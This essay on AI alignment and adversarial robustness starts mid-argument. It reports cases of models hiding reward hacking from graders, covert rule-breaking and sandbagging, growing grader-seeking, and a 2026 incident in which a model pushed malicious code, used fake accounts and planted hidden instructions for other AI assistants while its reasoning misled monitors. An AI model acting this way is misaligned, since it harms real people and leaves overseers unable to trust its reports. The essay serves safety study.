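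If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The shortcuts the model didn't mention then rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

Google also did a comparison run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other. However, both training runs were small, neither was part of any released model, Google analyzed them itself, and no outside group has published a replication. They show that this can happen, but not how often it has happened in released models.

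Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is harder to follow than it sounds. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic has also disclosed that it exposed its models' reasoning to pressure from graders, and "quite a lot" of it.

Some models may also be able to keep things out of their reasoning without any such accident. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any later model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

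### Training against covert actions

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports a direct test of whether training can remove hidden misconduct. The test was run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. They taught OpenAI's o3 written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained it to reason about those principles before acting. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%.

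The thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is better evidence than a good score on the scenarios used for training. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test. The team varied this awareness and found that models acted covertly less often when they were more aware of being tested, and more often when they were less aware. Schoen and colleagues concluded that awareness could explain part of the reduction, but could not say how much.

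This design is stronger than counting how often models mention tests, because a count cannot show that awareness changes behavior. But the experiment is hard for others to repeat because it required retraining a commercial model with its developer's help.

A model can also be aware of a grader without writing about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites measurements Anthropic made while training Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic monitored the model's internal signals and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5.

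### Learning what the grader wants

During training, a grader is supposed to reward what developers intend. As long as it does, a model that aims to do what developers intend behaves identically to one that aims only for the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell these models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For the first copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the two:

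$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader does not want } f)$$

The users' preference is always the opposite of the grader's, so a positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The team also tested company leadership and European law in place of the users. Changing the model's beliefs through training was important because models recognize simpler tests. When the conflict appeared in the prompt instead, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote code in the style the users preferred.

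The team applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so a general increase in responsiveness to invented documents does not fully explain the growth.

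The same method also worked in a test of honesty, where the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool but cannot finish its task without it. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In both conditions, the documents described company leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version was mostly following the grader against its developer's wishes.

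Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat. This is a useful check because Redwood trained the models without knowing how they would score, but it isn't an independent replication of the o3 result.

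That result comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or unclear in some of them. The model also had no safety training, so the result does not describe the public version of o3. It does show that ordinary reinforcement learning can push a model toward pleasing its grader. This is a problem for the audit cycle because developers usually fix a fault by rewarding better behavior, and a model that seeks reward may learn only that graders check for that fault. Højmark and colleagues cite early evidence of this from the 2025 study, in which safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

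### The attack on a real developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations.

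In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. According to the institute's own summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise. The institute's full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation, and separately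 asked it whether attacking would do harm.

With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. Auditors who only ask models what they would do, or what is right, could therefore badly overestimate how well the models behave.

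Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was not real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The investigators identified fifteen types of clearly invalid reason, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete tasks, but they had no information about the model's training to confirm this.

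This kind of reasoning is a problem for monitoring. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Mythos 5's reasoning was visible but misleading, whereas the model in Google's training run had not mentioned its shortcuts.

### Better scores and more awareness

To find out whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi and colleagues ran an automated audit with 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. They used Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

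| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
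| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

These figures cannot extend Leike's series because the scenarios are different, but they do show that the improvement of 2025 did not continue smoothly. Mythos 5, a model from mid-2026, behaved far worse here than its predecessor Opus 4.8. The rate also rose across three successive OpenAI models. Greater skill may be part of the reason. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles that a more capable model might have got around.

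The later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether alignment improved or the models just became better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time, and the later models did so much more often.

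Awareness alone could explain Opus 5's 1% attack rate only if the model suspected a test in about 98% of its runs. This rough estimate assumes that the model never attacks when it suspects an alignment test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 does, about 61% of the time. Because 98% is so high, some of the improvement is probably real. But models can suspect a test without writing it down, so nobody can rule out that awareness was nearly universal. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this question, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

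A model that thinks the internet services it is using are fake may attack them because it expects no harm, which would make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool outputs were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret. The instructions still ruled out the attacks, but Astra might have behaved differently on the real internet. GPT-5.6 Sol made this claim in 24% of runs and the other models in less than 10%, so their results are much less affected.

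The audit covers only cybersecurity exercises, and its conclusions about motives rely on what the models wrote. It is still the best outside test of recent models, because the institute chose the scenarios, had access to the models' full reasoning and tested two companies' products. The institute and Anthropic shared findings while they worked but published separate analyses, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The institute is giving its transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, for an independent review.

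### What outside reviewers could check

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the company's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and a March 2026 review covers the one on Opus 4.6. In the Summer 2025 report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to July 15 and raises the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it acknowledges that the evidence might still support "very low". Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, unnoticed fault that shows up in most situations. Its case rests partly on its alignment tests, and it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

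METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

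The reviewers checked Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal version of the report. They ran no tests of their own and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during that process. METR had extensive non-public data when it later reviewed a different section in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

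Outside scrutiny has already led a company to find an incident that its own search had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

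## Whether the comparison with alignment holds

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argued from the record on images to a warning about alignment. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- An aligned model has to behave well in the worst case, not only in ordinary use.
- The worst case includes inputs that someone has designed to make the model misbehave.
- Researchers wrote over nine thousand papers about a small version of this problem and made very limited progress.
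- Alignment researchers should therefore choose a problem that does not include the problem of adversarial examples.

Carlini told his audience not to take on a "strict superset" of his field's problem, because then "you're going to lose". This was advice about what to work on, not a prediction that alignment would fail. He said there were many ways to follow this advice but gave no examples.

### Whether alignment needs good behavior in the worst case

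Carlini studies attackers on the grounds that if a determined attacker cannot cause a failure, it is also very unlikely to happen by chance. But a model that an attacker can always fool may still rarely fail by accident.

Most of the misbehavior in the alignment record happened without an attacker. For example, nobody was trying to make Claude Mythos 5 attack a software maintainer. Good average behavior is also enough for many uses. A programming assistant that gets one task in a hundred wrong is still useful if tests or a reviewer catch the mistakes.

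Good average behavior is not enough when a single failure could do great damage. If a model does something disastrous in one task out of a million, 100,000 random tests will probably miss it, but a model that handles ten million tasks a day will do it about ten times daily. Developers therefore have to search for such failures deliberately, even if no user is looking for them.

The requirement is still narrower than in the image test, where every wrong label counts as a failure. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) focuses mainly on "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI system could succeed in going rogue. These are a small part of all possible inputs, but developers cannot safely put a model in such a situation to see what it does, so they have to predict its behavior from safer ones.

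FAR.AI's researchers proposed a similarly modest standard in 2023. They would count robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. In their example, a self-driving car in training earns 1 point for arriving and 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and it loses 10 points for crashing. Someone who puts up the stickers can waste the passengers' time but can't make the car crash. The car might be safe enough to use, even though an image classifier with a similar flaw would fail the usual robustness test.

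Carlini's first premise therefore holds for catastrophic actions but not for behavior in general. Even imperfect protection against those actions can be valuable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, found that the cost of breaking a model differed more than a hundredfold between companies.

### When training does the attacking

Training can play the role of a human attacker. FAR.AI's researchers pointed out that most plans for alignment use a second AI system to train or check the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second network called the reward model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. A bad answer that the reward model scores highly is in effect an adversarial example, and training makes the main model more likely to produce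 it. This can happen even if the main model doesn't intend to cheat.

The risk depends on how extensively the training searches for high-scoring answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. If a developer samples ten answers and keeps the one with the best score, such an answer turns up about 0.1% of the time. With 100,000 samples, it turns up almost every time.

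Reward models do make such mistakes, and sometimes give high scores to gibberish. Developers commonly limit the damage by penalizing the main model for moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the model before this training, and $r(y)$ the reward model's score for an answer $y$. The KL term measures how much the probabilities of answers have changed, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that change counts. The penalty works much like the 8/255 limit on changes to a picture, except that here the defender chooses the limit. A strict limit keeps the search too weak to find most of the reward model's errors, but it also restricts what $\pi$ can learn.

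FAR.AI's researchers rated the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and for methods in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. They thought the risk was lower for training that only imitates demonstrations. Tools that inspect a finished model are also safer, because training does not directly reward the model for fooling them. But if a company keeps adjusting its training until a model passes inspection, that model may be no better than the ones that failed.

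They favored designing alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable parts over waiting for robust ones. A company could keep its inspection tools separate from the main model and never train on their results. It could also use several checks that work in different ways. For graders that have to take part in training, they suggested periodically returning the main model to an earlier version and resuming training with the latest grader. The grader then only has to keep the same exploit from working twice, and a large difference between the old and new results would suggest that the model had been exploiting the grader.

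A critic of the proposal replied that ordinary RLHF already handles weak graders. If people keep rating new answers, they will mark down the ones the reward model overrated, and training on those ratings will correct the reward model. A weak grader would then only require more human ratings. A defender of the proposal partly agreed, but thought the number of extra ratings could be enormous if people had to correct most errors individually. The critic's argument also assumes that people can recognize a bad answer.

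Later evidence supports FAR.AI's concern. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier versions did, against the wishes of users or company leadership. This result is the strongest reason to think that alignment includes something like the adversarial example problem even without hostile users. Developers can make this problem easier, though, because they control how strongly training optimizes and which checks it can optimize against, while the defender in the standard image test controls neither.

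### Image robustness as a small model of alignment

Stanislav Fort, whose defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" did badly in Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation, thinks researchers should work on image robustness because it resembles alignment but is much simpler. People can recognize a tortoise but can't write down the rule they use, so developers teach it to a network through labeled examples. Developers also try to convey human values through examples and ratings. In both cases, the model can match people on almost everything they test and still behave very differently on other inputs.

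Fort stresses that such disagreements can be extremely rare and still extremely numerous. On the standard image test, each of a picture's 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, from 8 steps below the original to 8 above. This allows about $17^{3072}$, or $10^{3780}$, altered pictures. If only one in $10^{100}$ fooled the network, random testing would never find one, but about $10^{3680}$ would exist for an attacker to find. Fort therefore doubts that finding failures and training on them can ever be enough. He sees adversarial training as patching the space of possible inputs by hand, and thinks safety training for language models has the same weakness.

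The leaderboard results contradict the strongest version of this view. The robustness gained from adversarial training carries over to test pictures the network has never seen, so the network is not just memorizing a list of pictures. But each further point of robust accuracy took more resources than the last, which is roughly what Fort would expect.

The analogy also leaves out the fact that pictures have correct labels, while people disagree about values and often can't tell whether a complicated piece of work is good. Even an excellent image defense would therefore solve only part of alignment. Like Carlini's first premise, Fort's claim that image robustness "simply has to be solved" on the way to alignment is too strong, because a system can be safe enough without classifying every picture as people do.

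The nine thousand papers are weaker evidence that the problem is hard than they seem, because not all of them were serious attempts to solve it. Many tested their defenses badly, and most of the successful ones refined adversarial training. Carlini also concedes that the attacker in the standard test may be too powerful. The record shows slow progress on one strict version of the problem, mostly through one method.

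In the discussion after his talk, Carlini also said that language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers, because text offers far fewer dimensions to work with. An image can have a million values that change smoothly, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A thousand such choices still allow $10^{5000}$ prompts, more than the number of allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 picture. For an attacker, the more important difference is that text has no simple gradient to follow.

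Carlini worried more about evaluation. In 2024 he thought nobody knew how to test a language-model defense the way he tests image defenses. One common workaround is to search for prompts that make a model likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". Finding such a prompt proves that the defense can be broken, but if the search fails, other ways of getting the answer may still work.

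### How iteration can fail without an attacker

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) considers the same worry without relying on adversarial examples. In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this works for alignment, and that researchers should therefore concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

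Fixing visible problems can hide the remaining ones. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some developers fix errors, but it is easier to stop the program from reporting them, and eventually the software fails silently. He thinks RLHF also hides problems, because it rewards whatever people fail to notice. Google's accidental penalty on Gemini's written reasoning had nearly this effect.

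Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house and gets one that works perfectly. The design can easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody asks about that. Engine tests could not have revealed the main harm of leaded gasoline, because the damage to people's health took decades to appear. Asking a more knowledgeable AI for warnings helps only if people can judge the answers. A medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder can't tell which adviser is right if one says the powder will explode and the other says it gives visions.

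Finally, training may optimize something measurable instead of what people want. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF. Someone can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should. Trial and error can produce effective manipulation as well as good explanations, and Bob may say he is satisfied with either.

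Of Wentworth's three problems, only the hiding of problems has a close parallel in image research. Gradient masking hid the errors in many defenses, but researchers could expose it because they could check the labels of the altered pictures. They also knew what they were looking for and had a reasonable measure of it, yet progress was still slow. Alignment researchers would therefore face Wentworth's other two problems in addition to the difficulties that image researchers faced.

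Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, objects that Wentworth treats the possibility of iteration as fixed. Millidge thinks developers can make iteration possible by containing their systems, running them in secure simulations, studying their internal workings and learning as much as possible from weaker models. He also argues that scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments, so alignment would probably fail if it had to work on the first attempt. He concludes that even someone who expects iteration to be unsafe should try to make it safer.

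Millidge compares repeated testing to a familiar problem in statistics. Suppose a test passes a badly misaligned model 5% of the time, and a developer retrains such a model until it passes. If each version remains misaligned and has an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. Here each test could pass a bad model only 0.25% of the time, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. Millidge suggests scrutinizing models more closely if they have had more rounds of correction. He would also reserve some tests and tools that developers never train against, and abandon the whole process if one of these detects a problem.

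This is a good answer to the claim that iteration must fail, but it depends on companies following the rules under pressure. Google and Anthropic both exposed models' written reasoning to graders despite having reason not to. A company that has spent heavily on a model may also prefer to adjust it and try again rather than abandon it. Reserved tests catch only faults that somebody thought to test for.

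In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the alignment researcher Max Harms asks whether a very careful team could start with a partly corrigible AI, meaning one that mostly accepts correction and shutdown, and gradually make it fully corrigible. He imagines a system about as capable as a thousand fast, brilliant people working together. Harms thinks the plan would probably fail, while Wentworth is sure it would.

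Harms groups the dangers into three and guesses, on the high side, that sudden jumps in ability would ruin the plan with 25% probability, deception with 50%, and confusion about the goal with 70%. The chance of avoiding all three is

$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%$$

He presents this as thinking aloud, and the result depends heavily on his guesses. Lowering the risk from confusion to 50% raises the chance of success to 19%. The multiplication also assumes that the dangers are independent. If a team careful enough to avoid one danger would tend to avoid the others, the chance could be as high as 30% with his original numbers.

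The main disagreement in the replies was about what good behavior proves. Harms compares the problem to teaching algebra. A student who solves harder problems, explains the principles and does just as well when the teacher leaves the room probably understands algebra. A commenter replied that training selects only for what a model produces. Training can reward a model for appearing to search its own mind for faults, but not for actually doing so, and faking may be easier. The commenter added that people who rely on an indirect measure are usually wrong about what it measures.

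The record of research on image classifiers partly supports both of them. Published robust accuracy figures misled researchers for years, until better attacks made the figures much more reliable. But those researchers had the correct label for every image, and there is no equally simple check for corrigibility.

### How far Leike, Hubinger and Christiano extend the record

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees with Leike that current models behave fairly well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he writes that he would not expect developers to fail if they only had to train away faults that people can easily detect. He remains worried because he thinks developers have not yet reached the hard parts of alignment.

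One hard part of alignment begins when people can no longer check a model's work. Developers can now read a record of what a model did, judge whether it was acceptable, and correct the model accordingly. They would lose this ability to judge with a system much smarter than they are. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that developers had not yet reached this point.

Another route is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. These tasks reward gaining resources and influence, and might produce a model with lasting goals of its own. Such a model would have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changed those goals. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20 to 25% chance of causing a catastrophic problem, and in 2025 he still considered it the most worrying. He had become more optimistic about the initial training on text, lowering his estimate of its risk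 from 5–10% to 1–5%.

In 2025, Hubinger took some reassurance from the fact that misaligned models had usually revealed their motives in their written reasoning. That reassurance looks weaker now, because in 2026 Mythos 5's written reasoning was misleading enough that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged it. Automatic checks had become less reliable, but people could still see what was wrong when they read the record afterward, so the loss of correct answers that Hubinger fears had not yet happened.

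Christiano is more pessimistic about the near future. In his November 2026 lectures in Toronto, he said that models can recognize tests and already adjust to what an evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also argued for slowing development immediately. He put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, consider RLHF only a temporary fix because it trains models to get high scores rather than to pursue the goals people intended (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

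Yet Christiano doesn't dismiss the work Leike describes. According to Patel's (2026) introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control.

These views fit the same data. Leike's audits concern faults that a judge can recognize, while Hubinger and Christiano expect the decisive faults to be harder to recognize. Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks that are hard to grade, which gives some support to Hubinger and Christiano's worry. The record of image research cannot settle the disagreement, because image researchers always had the correct labels. It does show that progress can be slow even when the correct answers are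 known, which should make people cautious about the parts of alignment that look easy.

### Whether AI researchers would stall too

Nearly all the evidence about slow progress concerns human researchers. In 2026 AI systems solved many mathematical problems that people had been stuck on for decades, so people's long failure to solve a problem is no longer a good reason to expect it to stay unsolved. But mathematics has the unusual advantage that a program can check a formal proof completely, so an AI can make many attempts and people can trust a successful one without trusting the AI that wrote it.

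Image robustness has only part of this advantage. A program can check a successful attack or a certified defense, but it cannot efficiently confirm that an ordinary defense will withstand every allowed attack.

AI should therefore make faster progress on attacks and certificates than on ordinary defenses. This has already happened with attacks. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* broke 37% of the real image defenses they faced, and those in *Claudini* (2026) improved on existing methods of attacking language models.

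Apparently, no published work shows AI agents raising the record for image defenses. In the closest task in *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, the agents try to improve a digit classifier's defense against tampering with its training data, which is a different problem. The lack of published cases is weak evidence about what AI could do, because few people seem to have tried. The work looks well suited to agents, since CIFAR-10 pictures are small and an experiment produces a score automatically.

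That score would also be the main danger, because an agent that tries thousands of ideas and keeps whatever does best under AutoAttack might mostly discover new ways to mask gradients, as human researchers did. A second agent could attack each proposed defense, but a failed attack wouldn't prove that the defense is robust. Faster research would also have to find a different recipe, since Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that scaling up the present one would take an enormous amount of compute.

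Alignment is even harder to check. Agents can do well on parts of it that have a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) cites one such project, in which researchers at Anthropic used AI agents to study how weaker models can train stronger ones. Most other demonstrations of AI doing AI research have also used tasks with a fixed measure of success. There is much less evidence about how well agents handle open questions, such as whether a training method will still produce honest models once models are much more capable.

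This matters most for Christiano, who hopes, in Patel's summary, that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while they are rapidly improving. Hubinger also wants AI to do most of the research on the hard parts, but gives reasons why people can't simply wait for it. They first have to align the AI that does the research, which may require solving some of the hard parts. They also need enough experience with the problems to know what to ask for and whether the results are good. And if companies are racing each other, the AI may not have time to finish.

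Hubinger suggests ways to make more of alignment checkable. Researchers can build model organisms, which are models deliberately given known faults, and test whether a method finds or removes those faults. An AI doing the research could then run thousands of experiments and check the results against known answers, much as it can with image classifiers. But a method can score perfectly on every fault people know how to build and still miss one that arises on its own in a more capable model.

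## Signs that a research approach has reached its limit

A plateau in leaderboard scores cannot show whether more work of the same kind will help. Philosophers of science have long asked when scientists should stop defending an approach that keeps running into problems.

### Patches and predictions

Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", using shared methods on puzzles they expect to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that they ignore or explain away anomalies, results that don't fit, for as long as they can. An anomaly becomes serious when it undermines everyday work, for example by casting doubt on an instrument that everyone uses. Kuhn called a widespread loss of confidence a crisis. Gradient masking was a serious anomaly in this sense, because it cast doubt on the attacks that researchers used to measure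 robustness. Evaluation awareness may likewise cast doubt on alignment tests. Kuhn thought that no rule could settle how much an anomaly should count.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging whole research programs, meaning series of theories that share a core. A program is progressive if each new theory predicts something surprising and some of these predictions come true. It degenerates if its theories predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. *Imre Lakatos* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives his example of Halley's comet, which returned when and where Halley had calculated from Newton's theory. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists, who in his view explained away each failed prediction.

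By this standard, most of the broken image defenses belonged to a degenerating program. Their inventors explained why earlier defenses had failed and predicted that their own would be robust, but stronger attacks proved them wrong. Adversarial training did better. Schmidt and colleagues suggested in 2018 that more data would improve robustness, and experiments in 2019 found that it did.

Lakatos and his co-author Elie Zahar later also counted known facts in a theory's favor, as long as nobody had devised the theory's core to explain them. The equivalent in safety research is a fix that also reduces a fault it was not designed to address.

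The standard can give the wrong verdict. In 1974 Lakatos's colleague Peter Urbach argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were a degenerating program compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain. Paul Feyerabend also objected that if funders drop every degenerating program, they will end some that would have recovered, but if the verdict has no consequences, it is hardly a standard. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programs rather than giving advice, though researchers should admit their program's failures. The seven signs below are likewise best used as reasons to try other approaches before giving up on the current one.

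### Developers' results stay above independent ones

The simplest thing to track is the gap between the result developers report and the result outsiders get with an adaptive test of the same system. Testers should decide in advance which systems to include, such as every defense accepted at one conference, to avoid picking only weak ones.

For adversarially trained image classifiers, the gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and accuracy under the best known attack has nearly closed. On RobustBench, it exceeds one percentage point for only four of 98 networks. The true gap may be larger, because most of the 98 have probably never been tested with an attack designed for them. For new types of defense, the gap was still wide in 2024, when the accuracy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" fell from 62% under AutoAttack to 11% under a stronger attack.

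Nobody publishes a comparable series for alignment. The closest equivalent is the outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic says that both teams that reviewed its 2025 pilot report agreed with the reported level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the reported level of risk but found the evidence on misalignment inadequate.

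These reviews assess arguments and contain no failure rates. The reviewers' access also varied between reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a better series if METR repeats it in the same form.

A constant gap can also be a false alarm. If developers' figures rise from 60% to 80% while independent figures rise from 30% to 50%, the systems have improved even though the gap is still 30 points. The independent figure therefore needs tracking on its own.

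### Each gain costs more, and the projected ceiling is too low

Researchers can fit a curve to results from different amounts of computation and compare the level where it flattens with the level they need. Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that image robustness will level off near 90%, with each tenfold increase in computation adding less than two percentage points on average.

For a dangerous behavior, the required level may be far higher than 90%. If a model shows no failures in $N$ independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/N$. A thousand runs without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes about three million such runs.

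Anthropic's simple fixes for agentic misalignment suggest that faults of that kind don't take increasing effort to reduce. But nobody has published a curve showing how much effort each further reduction takes, or where progress would level off for faults that are hard to recognize.

A projected ceiling may belong to the recipe or the test rather than to the problem, as it partly does for image robustness.

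### Fixes do not carry over to new kinds of failure

To measure carry-over, developers can compare how much a fix reduces the failures it targeted with how much it reduces others:

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{relative drop in other failures}}{\text{relative drop in targeted failures}}$$

Carry-over is the relative drop in new failures divided by the relative drop in the failures that a fix targeted. It is 1 if the fix works equally well on both and 0 if it works only on the targeted failures. Suppose that undefended KataGo would lose 90% of its games to an attacker at 65,536 visits, which is in the middle of the plausible range. Training on hand-written positions cut losses to the known attack to zero, but a new adversary still won 56% of games. The relative drops are 100% and 38%, so the carry-over is about 0.4. For nine rounds of adversarial training, it is a little over 0.5.

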